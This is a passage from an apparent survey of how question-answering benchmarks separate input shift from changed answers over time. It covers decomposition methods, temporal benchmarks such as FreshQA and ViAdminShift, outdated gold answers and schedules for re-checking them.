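The safest course is to report these questions separately. Suppose 20% of the new questions are of a new type C, the rest are split equally between A and B, and the system gets 30% of type C right. The score is then 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.548. The fall on types A and B is still 0.21, which the evaluator can divide as before. Type C lowers the score by another 0.61 − 0.548 = 0.062. Under Zhang and Choi's convention, questions about new events belong to the input shift. If the mix is counted first, the input shift would account for 0.12 + 0.062 = 0.182 of the total fall.

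Guessing the missing old accuracy can make an output shift appear that never happened. If the evaluator assumes that the system would once have scored 0.50 on type C, as it did on type B, the re-weighted old score is 0.66 and the remainder is 0.112. The changed answers account for 0.072 of that, and the other 0.04 comes from the error in the guess. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that train a model on one dataset and test it on another. The model's errors on inputs unlike its training data can look like a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

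Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two dates only where the inputs overlap. They define a shared mix that gives an input a large share only if it is common at both dates:

shared share of q ∝ P_old(q) P_new(q) / (P_old(q) + P_new(q))

Their method, called DISDE, then divides the loss into three terms:

1. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old answers. This is large if familiar but difficult inputs have become more common.
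2. Changing from old to new answers on the shared mix. This is the output shift.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the new mix, with the new answers. This is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

In the example with types A and B, the shared mix is about 68% type A. The output part is the loss on type A, 0.18, multiplied by that share. The other methods use the same formula with a different share:

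| Method | Type A's share | Input part | Output part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 50% | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Average of both orders | 65% | 0.093 | 0.117 |
| DISDE, terms 1 and 3 combined | 68% | 0.087 | 0.123 |
| Answers first | 80% | 0.066 | 0.144 |

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. The losses below are in percentage points, with standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

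| Trained on → tested on | Familiar but difficult inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 → everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 → everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The researchers had left education out of the data for the West Virginia model. Maryland's residents tend to be better educated, so people who looked alike in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The missing education data had the same effect as a missing date has on factual questions. In the last row, re-weighting the training data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

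DISDE requires a measure that is an average over individual examples, such as exact match or the F1 used in question answering, which scores each reply separately. This rules out calibration error and AUROC, which depend on groups or pairs of answers.

### Other causes in the remainder

If the output part is calculated as a remainder, it includes everything that the re-weighting missed. Suppose the system scores 0.70 on the easy half of type B and 0.30 on the hard half. If the hard questions grow to three-quarters of type B, accuracy on type B falls to 0.40 and the total score to 0.56. When the mix is counted first, the output part rises from 0.09 to 0.14. No further answers have changed, so the extra 0.05 is an input shift within type B.

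Finer types would reveal this, but they would leave fewer old questions of each type and more new questions without a match. Chen (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, notes that re-weighting struggles when old and new inputs don't overlap or have many dimensions. Question text has a great many dimensions. Small samples are a problem even with two types. If only 20 of 1,000 old questions were type B and half of the new questions are, the re-weighted score has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

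If re-weighting fails to explain the loss, that is weak evidence of an output shift. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), re-weighting recovered at most 15% of the loss. The paper concludes that a change in the inputs or in the frequency of labels can't alone explain the loss, but it also gives small samples as the likely reason re-weighting recovered so little.

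The system itself may also have changed. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines how a retrieval-based system's replies change when its document collection does. On one set of search queries, exact match fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but 46 of 800 replies went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Another 155 changed from one wrong answer to another. Some of these replies might also have changed if the researchers had rerun the system with the same documents. An evaluator who overlooked a change of documents would attribute its net effect to input shift or output shift.

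If annotators have re-answered the old questions, as in a fixed panel, the evaluator can measure the output part directly by scoring the same saved replies against both sets of gold answers. In the first example, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.676, so the output part would be 0.144. Changes in the system or the question mix can't affect that figure.

### A test built for question answering

Dua and colleagues designed a test that uses 100 labelled examples to identify the type of shift between Wikipedia questions and those from another subject area. It has two parts, both of which use a system trained on Wikipedia:

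- For the inputs, the retriever scores how well each question matches passages from across the sample. If the scores are closer to putting all the weight on the correct passage than to treating all passages alike, the inputs count as compatible.
- For the outputs, the reader assigns a likelihood to each of the answers in the sample. If these likelihoods are about as far from uniform as they are for Wikipedia questions, the outputs count as compatible.

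The next table gives results for six datasets. A positive retriever score means compatible inputs, and a reader score near zero means compatible outputs. In the classification, "concept" corresponds to an output shift and "covariate" to an input shift.

| Dataset | Retriever | Reader | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.30 | 0.18 | Concept |
| Quasar-T (trivia) | 0.20 | 0.17 | Concept |
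| Quasar-S (programming) | −0.67 | 0.08 | Covariate |
| CliCR (medical cases) | −0.88 | 0.24 | Full |
| NewsQA (news) | −0.20 | 0.18 | Full |
| SearchQA (trivia) | 0.62 | −0.01 | None |

They then trained the system further on artificial questions made from the new subject's texts. Two methods needed no labelled examples. One removed a name or term from a sentence to make a fill-in-the-blank question, and the other used a model trained on Wikipedia to write ordinary questions. A third method showed a large language model eight examples from the new dataset and had it write sentences, which were turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. The table gives F1 scores and includes only the better of the two methods that used no labelled examples.

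| Dataset | Before | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 45.4 | 49.4 (blanks) | 50.6 |
| Quasar-T | 34.9 | 44.7 (questions) | 45.9 |
| Quasar-S | 10.2 | 21.8 (blanks) | 34.2 |
| CliCR | 6.1 | 10.6 (questions) | 19.4 |
| NewsQA | 18.6 | 21.2 (blanks) | 23.4 |
| SearchQA | 34.6 | 38.8 (blanks) | 37.7 |

Dua and colleagues conclude that the type of shift predicts which remedy will work. Without examples, the three datasets with a concept or covariate shift gained 8.5 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the two with a full shift. But SearchQA, which supposedly had no shift and little to gain, improved by 4.2 points, slightly more than BioASQ. They also report that eight examples added an average of 12.1 points on the full-shift datasets, but their own scores give about 9, less than the gain of about 13 on the three datasets with a concept or covariate shift. Using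 eight examples every time, regardless of the test's result, would have been the best choice for five of the six datasets.

The classifications are uncertain. A reader score of 0.08 counts as close to zero but 0.17 doesn't, and six datasets are too few to determine where the cutoff should be. SearchQA must also differ from the training data in some way that matters, despite its "no shift" label, because a reader trained on SearchQA scored 60.3, far above the original 34.6.

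The test has a more basic problem with ageing answers, because it measures how well a Wikipedia-trained system suits a new subject. BioASQ's "concept shift" means that the reader was worse at picking out correct biomedical answers, which can happen without any medical fact changing. The test can also find compatible outputs after an answer has changed, if the reader has a current passage. In the 2022 version of the paper, Dua and colleagues call determining the type of shift "quite challenging".

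## What should a robustness benchmark measure, and how?

A robustness benchmark should measure separately how much accuracy a system loses when people ask different questions and how much it loses when the correct answers change. Most existing benchmarks test mainly one of these shifts, and some mix them. The gold answers in older benchmarks also go out of date, so an evaluator who relies on them can mark correct replies wrong.

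### Which shift do existing benchmarks test?

Cross-dataset benchmarks test an input shift. The best known, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019), converted 18 question-answering datasets to one format. Teams trained their systems on six of them, including Wikipedia, news and trivia questions, and the organisers scored the systems on the other twelve, including biomedical abstracts, film plots and school exams. Every answer is a string of words from the accompanying passage, so it stays correct as long as the passage doesn't change.

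But several things change at once between these datasets. The average passage has 25 tokens (words or parts of words) in one dataset and 792 in another. Some question writers had read the passage and others had not. Some datasets began as multiple-choice tests, and the organisers removed the options. The best of ten teams averaged an F1 of 72.5 on the held-out datasets, 10.7 points above the organisers' baseline. These scores rank the systems on unfamiliar material, but a low score on one dataset could mean either that its questions are unfamiliar or that they are hard. Miller and colleagues' four test sets, which include human scores, make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

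Benchmarks built from news also test mostly an input shift. In *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022), every test question has a date in 2020 on which someone could have asked it. About half the questions concern an article published in the month before that date, and the rest concern articles from as far back as 2007. DeepMind (2022) described the aim as studying how models adapt to new information to answer questions about new events. Each question has answers for one date only, so the benchmark cannot show an answer changing. For example, the question of how many countries had committed to net zero emissions "as of today's date" would test an output shift only if someone asked it again later.

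StreamingQA's (Liška et al.) main strength is that it gave the same questions to a model trained on news up to the end of 2019 and to one retrained on news up to the end of 2020, so a difference in difficulty between old and new questions can't explain the gap between the two models. But the recent questions were recent only for models of that period, since training data that run to 2026 may include all the articles.

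*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by adding about 30 questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. The paper estimates that about 12% of the questions need no recent information. One of these mentions that Microsoft had just retired Internet Explorer and asks when the browser first appeared. Such questions are rare examples of input shift without output shift, because a recent event prompts the question but doesn't change its answer. Most of the other questions are about new events. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered 66.5% of a year's multiple-choice questions correctly with current search results and 44.9% without any documents.

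Stanford AIMS's *RealTime QA* page lists 7,877 items and marks the benchmark as saturated, which normally means that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. Those scores are weak evidence of how the systems would do on next week's quiz, since newer models may have been trained on the news behind the old quizzes.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a benchmark that tests an output shift by keeping the same 600 questions and updating the answers. The questions fall into four equal groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within about a year, and those with a false premise. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question an expected date for its next review.

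However, the answer to a question in a fast-changing group has not necessarily changed. *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could be right by repeating an old answer. Questions can also move between groups. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become a fast-changing question if he remarried. A group's score can therefore change between versions because the group contains different questions.

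In October 2024 the project promised weekly updates in its repository, FreshLLMs, and kept earlier versions available. A copy of the repository's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a version from 6 May 2025 as the latest. The copy may be out of date, so this doesn't show that the updates have stopped.

Two other benchmarks extend the approach. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) introduces RT-QA, which uses programs to collect current answers from live websites and so could cover answers that change too quickly for a weekly review by hand. Phan and Nguyen also describe EvolvingQA, which Kim and co-authors built in 2024 from monthly changes to Wikipedia. It has 23,283 questions about edited facts, 49,504 about unchanged facts and 198,109 about new facts. Of the benchmarks here, it comes closest to covering both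 shifts separately. Its weaknesses are that GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and that the published tests cover only further training of T5.

| Benchmark | What differs between the questions or dates | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|
| MRQA | Passages, questions and how they relate | Input, with differences in difficulty |
| StreamingQA | New questions about 2020 news | Mostly input |
| RealTime QA | New quiz questions each week | Mostly input |
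| FreshQA | Updated answers to the same questions | Output |
| RT-QA | Answers collected again from live websites | Output |
| SituatedQA | Newer answers to old search queries | Output |
| EvolvingQA | Edited, unchanged and new facts | Both, in separate groups |

### How much do old gold answers distort scores?

Many evaluators still use benchmarks that nobody updates. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark. Its gold answer for the world's most populous country is China, so a model that correctly answers "India" gets no credit.

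They examined five benchmarks and eight language models. A language model first picked out the time-dependent questions. Then an automated search on 18 and 19 July 2025 looked for the current answer to each one. For question i, let yᵢ be the benchmark's gold answer, yᵢ* the answer the search found and ŷᵢ the model's reply. N is the number of time-dependent questions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

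- Dataset Drift Score = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*]. This is the share of gold answers that are out of date.
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]. This is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer but the benchmark counts it as wrong.
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/N) Σ (1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ*] − 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]). This is the model's accuracy on current answers minus its accuracy on the stored ones.

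All three measures use only time-dependent questions as the denominator. The table also gives the second measure as a share of the whole benchmark for GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Time-dependent questions | Reported share of those out of date | Current replies marked wrong, of time-dependent questions | Current replies marked wrong, of all questions |
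|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2 | 37.1 | 19.9 | 0.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8 | 63.8 | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6 | 36.9 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2 | 28.3 | 22.1 | 2.5 |

The paper's main result is that between 24.19% and 63.78% of time-dependent gold answers were out of date, but both figures are probably mistakes. They match, to two decimal places, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the current answers to the same two benchmarks. They also conflict with the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini's reply matched the current answer 77.8% of the time: 17.1% matched only the current answer, and 60.7% matched the gold answer too. A reply can match both only if the two answers agree, so at most 39.3% of the gold answers can be out of date.

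Replies that matched exactly one of the two answers give a lower limit. For BoolQ these were 29.8% of the total, so the true figure should be between 30% and 39%. For Natural Questions, the same calculation gives at least 35%. An automated judge decided which answers matched, and its errors could move these limits slightly. Such errors could explain why the calculated minimum for SelfAware is about one point above the reported figure, but the discrepancies for BoolQ and Natural Questions are far too large for that explanation.

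The search for current answers adds another uncertainty. Reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of 105 answers accurate. A wrong answer from the search will usually make a valid gold answer look outdated. If about 10.5% of all the answers were wrong, and each error on a valid gold answer created a false mismatch, TriviaQA's 37% would fall to about 30%. The model that selected the questions also made errors. In a check of 150 questions, it found all the time-dependent ones, but the published scores imply that about one in six of those it selected didn't depend on time.

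Even with these corrections, a large minority of the time-dependent gold answers were probably out of date. The effect on a benchmark's total score is much smaller, because most of its questions don't depend on time. A benchmark's age is a poor guide to how many of its answers are outdated, because that depends on the date of each gold answer. TruthfulQA is five years newer than TriviaQA but has about the same reported share of outdated answers, and SelfAware took many of its questions from older datasets.

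### Outdated answers can change a ranking

An outdated gold answer can also give credit for a stale reply. This follows from the definitions, because replies that match both answers cancel out of the Temporal Alignment Gap:

gap = current replies marked wrong − stale replies marked right

The gap can therefore be near zero even when there are many errors in both directions. The table gives percentages for three models on BoolQ's time-dependent questions. The last column can be calculated from the others.

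| Model | Score with old answers | Score with current answers | Current replies marked wrong | Stale replies marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 57.6 | 7.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 63.8 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.3 | 77.8 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

With the old answers, Llama 3.1 8B leads Qwen2.5-14B by 11 points, but with the current answers it trails by 6. BoolQ has only yes-or-no answers, so part of this reversal could come from a tendency to say "yes" or "no" rather than from knowledge. Still, it shows that an old benchmark can favour a model whose knowledge is equally old. Across all of BoolQ, the change would shift the gap between the two models by about 2.4 points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

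BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question. When Jiang and colleagues included the passage, Qwen2.5-7B went from slightly favouring current answers (a gap of +2.67 percentage points) to clearly favouring old ones (−12.22). Seven of the eight models shifted toward old answers. Each reply that switches from the current answer to the old one lowers the gap by two replies, because it removes a current answer and adds an old one. So 34 switches among BoolQ's roughly 450 time-dependent questions would be enough to produce Qwen2.5-7B's change.

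A reply that gives the old answer is still correct if the task is to report what a passage supports, but it is out of date if the task is to tell a user what is true today. An evaluator has to decide which task the benchmark tests before updating its answers. If the task is reading, the updated answers also need new passages that support them.

### One reform, with unchanged places as controls

Phan and Nguyen's ViAdminShift leaves little doubt about what changed and when. It covers a Vietnamese reform that merged provinces and, on 1 July 2025, replaced 10,035 wards (here, any of the smallest administrative units) with 3,321. The 7,995 benchmark items come from the official conversion table, so the gold answers do not depend on anyone's judgement. The table agreed with an independently built mapping on 10,564 of its 10,565 pairs of old and new wards.

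For most questions whose answer changed, the benchmark also stores the earlier answer. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. A scorer can therefore tell an outdated answer from other mistakes.

The reform left some places unchanged, and these serve as controls. Phan and Nguyen sort the ward questions into four groups, by whether the province changed and whether the ward changed. The seven small models that had no knowledge of the reform answered 73% to 91% of questions correctly when neither had changed. When both had changed, they answered at most 1% correctly and gave the old answer 88% to 95% of the time. Their errors therefore came mainly from outdated knowledge, not from a lack of knowledge about Vietnamese geography.

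The control group is weaker evidence than it looks, because it contains only 43 wards and its questions name the unit that is also the correct answer, so a model can do well by repeating the name. Even so, it showed that part of Muse-Glimmer's trouble was applying the reform too widely. That model, which had information about the reform, answered only 40% of the control questions correctly and 35% to 42% of the others. When asked which ward an area now belonged to, it gave another ward for 80% of the control areas, although nothing had changed there. Testing only changed answers would have suggested that Muse-Glimmer needed more information about the reform.

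To check whether models lacked the new knowledge or had it but didn't use it, Phan and Nguyen asked each model about merged provinces in questions that named the reform. A model passed if it gave only the new province at least half the time. Most of the 20 models that passed usually gave the old province when asked without a cue. Naming the reform can also give away part of the answer. MiniMax-M3 never gave the new province without a cue, but did so for 43% of questions that mentioned the reform, probably by guessing a likely merger partner. This was still below the pass mark. A date alone raised its score to at most 8%, so a date is a safer cue than a description of the event.

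The scoring categories also matter. Phan and Nguyen label each reply as current only, outdated only, both, or neither. When Claude Opus 4.8 received dated questions, 14% of its replies gave only the new province, 10% gave only the old one, and 72% named both, usually in explanations that ended with the new one. A scorer that accepts only the new name would treat these explanations the same as replies that give only the old name, although the explanations are much less likely to mislead a user.

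ViAdminShift covers only one reform in one country, and its questions come from templates. Its wards are also not independent, because all the wards in a merged province share the same old and new province. If a model gets none of 80 independent questions right, its true accuracy is probably below about 5%. The 80 wards in one of the main tests come from only 24 provinces, so Phan and Nguyen put the upper limit at 14%. Any benchmark built on large events needs this adjustment, because a thousand questions about one event can test only a few dozen facts.

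### A design that keeps the two shifts apart

EvolvingQA's groups and ViAdminShift's controls suggest a general design with four groups of questions. The evaluator varies whether the questions resemble those the system was trained on and, separately, whether the answers have changed since training. The scores below are invented.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 80% correct | 25% current, 50% stale, 25% otherwise wrong |
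| Unfamiliar questions | 60% correct | 20% current, 35% stale, 45% otherwise wrong |

The score is 20 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones when the answers are unchanged, and 55 points lower on familiar questions whose answers have changed than on those whose answers have not. The effect on the overall score also depends on how many questions each shift affects. If 30% of users' questions are now unfamiliar and nothing else has changed, the overall score falls by 6 points. If 8% of answers have changed and all the questions are familiar, it falls by 4.4 points. The input shift would then be the bigger problem, even though a changed answer causes a larger drop per affected question. When both shifts occur, part of the loss is a joint effect, as in the earlier calculations.

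Unfamiliar questions with unchanged answers should be about facts that were settled before training ended. They can come from a new group of users or cover a subject that was rare in the training data. Questions about new events are also an input shift, but they belong in a fifth group. A closed-book system cannot have learned their answers, so including them with the other unfamiliar questions would make it look unable to handle unfamiliar questions when it only lacks the facts.

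For the changed answers, the evaluator needs the following:

1. Fix the questions at the start, with their wording and their group.
2. Record each gold answer with its source, the date it became correct and the date of the last check. When it changes, keep the old answer and add the new one.
3. Classify a question as changed by comparing its answers on the two dates, so that a question that could have changed but didn't stays in the unchanged group.
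4. Match each changed question with a similar unchanged one, such as a minister who left office with one who stayed.
5. Report current, stale, mixed and otherwise wrong replies separately, along with refusals.
6. State when the system replied, which dates its prompt contained and where they appeared.

Matching matters most when the system has been updated or its prompt has changed. For a frozen system, it is enough to score the same saved replies against both sets of gold answers, as described earlier. But if the developer adds a date to every prompt or loads new documents, only questions whose answers have not changed will show whether the fix made correct answers wrong. Permanent facts make poor controls for this. FreshQA's never-changing questions include one about the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, and a system could learn to change every answer about a minister,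 including those that are still correct, and still get that question right.

Separate scores help because systems with the same accuracy can need different repairs. Suppose two systems each give the current answer to 40% of the changed questions. The first gives stale answers to 50% and other wrong answers to 10%, while the second gives stale answers to 5% and other wrong answers to 55%. The first needs newer information or a better way of using it. The second lacks knowledge of the subject and would probably also do badly on the unchanged questions. Storing old answers also lets an evaluator check the limit described earlier, that one reply can't match two incompatible answers.

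Refusals need their own category for a similar reason. FreshQA gives no credit for a refusal, so a system that refuses can score the same as one that confidently gives outdated answers. On FreshQA's fast-changing questions, GPT-4 declined to answer 60%, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. A benchmark should also record the system's confidence in each reply, because a system that abstains needs to recognize which of its answers are stale as well as avoid giving them.

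### How often should someone check the answers?

The right interval depends on how long the answers last. If changes happen at random and an answer lasts D days on average, a set of answers checked every r days will on average be out of date by this share:

1 − (D/r)(1 − e^(−r/D))

When r is much shorter than D, this is close to r/(2D). An evaluator who wants at most 2% outdated answers therefore has to check them about every 0.04 × D days:

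| Average time an answer lasts | Longest interval between checks for 2% outdated |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 hour |
| 1 month | 1 day |
| 1 year | 15 days |
| 4 years | 2 months |

If a benchmark's answers last a week on average and are updated weekly, 37% would be out of date at a randomly chosen moment, although nearly all would be right on the day of the update. If they last a year on average, only about 1% would be out of date. Because answers can change between updates, Vu and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate as close as possible to the release of a new version.

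An evaluator could use the recency classes from Piryani and colleagues to help schedule these checks, and their stationarity labels to find questions that need a varying schedule, such as the one about the Olympic medal table. These labels are mostly model-generated, so the evaluator should replace them with observed durations once an answer has changed a few times.

A scheduled change needs only one check, on the scheduled day. If the gold answers have exact dates, an evaluator can also score a reply later against the answer that was correct when the system replied. For example, if a system said on 18 July 2026 that Argentina held the World Cup, an evaluator scoring the reply in August would still mark it correct.

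The date of the reply and the date of any search both matter. Kasai and colleagues ran GPT-3 with Google search at different times after each week's questions appeared. Its score stayed high or improved for about 24 hours and then fell substantially. RT-QA makes the reference point clear by putting the current time in the prompt, down to the second. Published results should still include the prompt, because a date in it can affect the score. In six weeks of RealTime QA, adding dates lowered closed-book GPT-3's multiple-choice accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7%, although on only about 180 questions.

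Answers based on official records also need a date. Phan and Nguyen's gold answers describe Vietnam on 1 July 2025. By September 2026, further decisions had changed the status of some provinces and wards, and the answers to four questions were correct only for the original date. Phan and Nguyen plan to leave released versions unchanged and build later versions from new official sources, so evaluators can repeat an old test and run a current one.

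### What the alternatives give up

The easiest way to avoid outdated gold answers is to put the date in the question, as Sobhani and colleagues do for Bangladeshi customs rules. Such questions can test whether a system finds the right version of a rule, which lawyers and customs agents need to do.

But a dated question has no output shift. It also makes the task easier for systems that already have the new information, such as the models that named Vietnam's new provinces mainly when the question included a date. Using only dated questions would therefore overstate how well those models serve people, who usually don't include a date. If the benchmark had only undated questions, the models would seem never to have learned about the reform. Asking each question both ways shows whether a model lacks the new information or has it but doesn't use it.

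Sobhani and colleagues also score dates strictly. When a reply must contain one date, it scores zero if the date is wrong and 0.5 if the date is right but the rest of the answer is wrong. This rule gives no credit to answers from the wrong period, but the total combines date errors with content errors. A score of 50% could mean that half the replies were fully correct, or that every reply had the right date and the wrong content. Counting the two kinds of error separately would distinguish these cases.

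Replacing old questions with new ones also avoids outdated answers and makes systems less likely to have seen the questions in training. However, each replacement introduces an input shift. If a system scores 70% on one week's news quiz and 62% on the next, its knowledge may have become outdated, or the second quiz may have been harder or about less familiar subjects. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because the two quizzes have no questions in common.

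A benchmark that keeps the same questions forever gradually stops representing what users ask, because people's interests change. If its questions and answers are public, they can also enter a later model's training data. A model that has memorised a 2024 version of the benchmark might even give stale answers more often on the benchmark than to ordinary users.

A workable compromise is to keep one question set fixed to measure changed answers and regularly replace part of a second set to measure changed questions. After each replacement, the evaluator should run the same frozen system on the old and new versions of the second set on the same day, with current gold answers for both. If the system scores 70% on the old version and 62% on the new one, the 8-point difference comes from the questions, not the passing of time, and the evaluator can adjust for it when comparing later scores with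 earlier ones.
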